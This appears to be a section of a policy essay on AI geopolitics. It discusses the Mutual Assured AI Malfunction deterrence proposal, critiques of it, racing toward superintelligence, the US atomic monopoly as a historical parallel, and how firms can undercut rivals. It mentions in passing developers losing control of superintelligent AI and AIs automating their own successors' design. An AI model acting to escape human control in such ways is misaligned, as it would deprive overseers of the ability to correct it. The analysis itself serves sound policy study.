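*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that looks likely to produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If every state expects this, none should make an open bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

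The argument has three premises: rivals can see the project, they can damage it, and they believe it threatens them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend all three in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and most laboratories have lax security, so spies can get in. States could hack the data centres, bomb them, or block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They would feel threatened because a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to disarm their nuclear forces. Even an ally might be alarmed, since the developer could lose control of the system.

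Attacks would escalate in stages, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on these stages in advance, allow inspections and put data centres far from cities. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though as part of a conflict with the United States rather than to slow AI research.

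Secrecy weakens the first premise. Satellites can find a data centre but not what its owner has discovered. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may focus too much on chips, computing power and buildings and miss new algorithms, architectures and ways of using data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. He also expects a leader to spread false information to look less advanced than it is and so reduce the risk of sabotage.

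Secrecy also strengthens the third premise. A rival that can't see how far along the leader is may assume the worst. If it also can't steal the leader's methods or weights, it loses its least violent way of keeping up. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it gave up hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its best models. A company thinking only about its competitors would overlook this disadvantage of strong security.

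Strong security has a mixed effect on the second premise. RAND's highest security levels, with isolated networks and guarded sites, would make hacking much harder. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that such measures would probably concentrate a project in fewer places, where a single military attack could do more damage. Strong security may therefore prevent the mildest forms of sabotage, such as hacking, while leaving the project exposed to the most dangerous.

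The third premise also depends on what officials think AI can do. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes the dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. Convincing officials that powerful AI will change the world may make a preventive war more likely, but keeping them ignorant hardly seems responsible. Rendall and colleagues think that many officials still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such complacency may lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of the technology, but it also makes them less likely to start a war over AI.

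### The critics of deterrence by sabotage

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence depends on having a nuclear attack as a clear red line, and that AI has no equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They add that a line need not be exact. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid.

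That comparison is not very convincing. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, whereas AI can take over research gradually. Claude went from leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research to leading 26% in six months. No single event in that period would have shown a foreign government that Anthropic had crossed a line, and there are few obvious events between 26% and full automation. David Abecassis makes a similar point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysis, where he compares this gradual progress to an aggressor taking territory in pieces too small to justify a war.

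Abecassis also worries that a recursion could finish before anyone noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months or years. If that proves wrong, they say, states could agree on an earlier line. Abecassis would prefer an earlier line anyway, such as a limit on making advanced chips or on gathering them in large data centres. Outsiders can observe both more easily, but an earlier line would delay the benefits of advanced AI.

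A state that can't see what a rival is doing would not solve that problem by demanding inspections under threat of sabotage. As MIRI points out, a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, and the inspectors who could detect it would arrive only after the threat had worked. The state could instead threaten other targets, even ones unrelated to AI, but that would be much more dangerous blackmail.

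Another criticism is that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could return to the last good copy after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued more slowly. He had not yet seen spying, hacking or even missile strikes halt AI development in a game. Katzke and Futerman cite a different war game, in which states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The outcome of a game depends on its players and rules, so neither result is strong evidence about real governments.

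A delay matters less when the lead is longer. An attack that delayed the leader by three months would erase most of a four-month lead but only a sixth of an 18-month one. If secret methods gave the leader the longer lead, rivals would have to attack repeatedly or do much more damage in a single attack to erase most of it.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt that a threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose its programme whether it gave it up or was attacked for continuing, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful because the state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. Their reply is reasonable, but these effects fall short of deterrence, since the project would continue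 at a slower pace and under attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best response to Arnold is that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whatever strategy governments adopt. They are right that a secret project can frighten people who have no theory of sabotage. But Arnold's concern is that governments with sabotage plans ready, perhaps set to start automatically, would act on bad information faster. Some other critics would rather not rely on threats at all. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to survive the arrival of advanced AI, however it happens, rather than try to win or restrict the race.

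### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

People who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these beliefs for the sake of argument, but argue that they are reasons not to race. If spies can steal the American project's results, China keeps pace and the United States gains little. Otherwise, China has reason to attack before the project is finished.

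Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this dilemma and reject each of them. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race. China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. The United States might hide how near it was to success, but they consider this unlikely because a rival could watch the project's energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers.

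Their point about hiding is only partly right. As Arnold's example of DeepSeek shows, a project with visible data centres may still be able to hide its progress. This combination may be the most dangerous, because rivals know they have something to fear but not how soon. By keeping its methods secret, the leader then also hides its position, even if it doesn't want to.

They argue that racing has two other dangers. An advantage big enough to overwhelm a superpower would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which would make developers more likely to lose control of it. The few people in charge of a secret American project would also have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

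Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to. In their example, both states get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (their table swaps these last two payoffs, which doesn't fit their argument). On these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so inspections can be far from perfect.

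That result depends on how much a state would gain by winning alone. If the lone racer got 8, each state would need to be more than one-third sure that the other would not race. If the lone racer got more than 10, each state would do better to race whatever the other did. People who favour racing may well believe that winning alone is worth that much. Katzke and Futerman answer that the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny make it worth far less.

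They give another example of what inspections could achieve. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. An inspection system that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse that decision. However, inspectors who can confirm that a state isn't building superintelligence may also learn things that the state has good reason to hide. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable, because outsiders can already see the largest data centres and a state could keep its military AI at other sites.

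In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a preventive war is likely, because cyberattacks might not be enough to eliminate a rival's programme and both countries at the frontier have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

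They also describe how a war could start without anyone planning to stop a project. AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger and both expect to win. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Neither China nor the United States has adopted the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. If they are right, an American project that became secretive to win a race might start one. They recommend that governments share AI safety research even with rivals, much as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

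### The American atomic monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb, and its experts expected the Soviet Union to build one eventually. That kind of lead should tempt a leader to act against its rival. General Leslie Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's means of making them. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, called for preventive strikes, though he mostly argued for threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control.

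The United States tried to bargain first. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and stop its own programme before the United States disarmed. Fearon's argument helps explain why it refused, since it would have had to trust a stronger rival to keep a promise later.

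Historians give several reasons why the United States did not attack. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and it had sent most of its army home. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill as many as 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its ability to invade Western Europe. Even a successful war would have left the United States with an enormous country to occupy.

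The United States also thought it had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month. In Bas and Coe's terms, the United States was still waiting when its monopoly ended. A better estimate might not have led to war, though, because many officials found the idea of a surprise attack repugnant. President Truman said in 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

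The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that American officials took preventive war more seriously in the years after the Soviet test than scholars had assumed. This fits the theory, because the American advantage then looked as if it would soon expire, but the officials still did not choose war. The American nuclear monopoly hadn't even been much use for making threats, since the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb.

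Other nuclear programmes did provoke attacks. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before the first Chinese test in 1964, but decided against it. States have attacked weaker opponents but have generally been unwilling to start a war with a great power, even one without the bomb. The United States and China are both great powers with nuclear weapons, which makes open war over an AI project unlikely. Covert sabotage is much more plausible, because a hacker can damage a data centre without killing anyone and the government responsible can deny involvement.

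### What companies can do to rivals

A company that leads in AI has no missiles and can't lawfully hack its competitors, so it has to attack them through hiring, lawsuits, prices and lobbying. Hiring can do the most damage quickly, though rivals can hire the leader's staff too. Inflection left the frontier when Microsoft took on most of its staff in 2024.

Suing over stolen trade secrets is awkward for a company that relies on secrecy. California law requires the company to identify the secrets with reasonable precision before it can demand related documents from the other side. Courts can keep the description from the public, but the defendant's lawyers, and often its experts, will see it. The suit may also fail, as xAI's suit against OpenAI did.

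By cutting prices, a leader can use its secret methods against a rival without revealing them. In the gap model, a leak rate of 1 gave the leader methods about 1.5 times as efficient as its rival's. If that advantage applied to running models as well as training them, the leader could supply the same service for two-thirds of the computing cost. If the leader priced the service at that cost, a rival that matched the price would lose a third of its own computing cost on each sale. The rival could survive for years if its investors were willing to cover the losses. The price would also give it a clue about the leader's costs, though it couldn't tell whether the leader was selling at a loss too.

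A company's reason to cut prices also depends on how long it expects its lead to last. If it expects rivals to catch up within months, it may sell cheaply now to win customers who will find it inconvenient to switch later. If it expects to stay ahead, it can charge more and spend the profit on research.

Lobbying lets a company use the powers of a state. For example, the chip export limits that Amodei supports would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying around a race with China comes from the technology industry, and quote Mark Zuckerberg on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Companies may sincerely believe in the danger from China, but they also profit from policies that favour them and know more about the technology than officials do.

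This kind of lobbying can make the companies less safe. If a company persuades its government that its next model could decide the balance of power, foreign governments will hear the same claim. They may then have a reason to attack its data centres, which they didn't have when they thought of it as a business.
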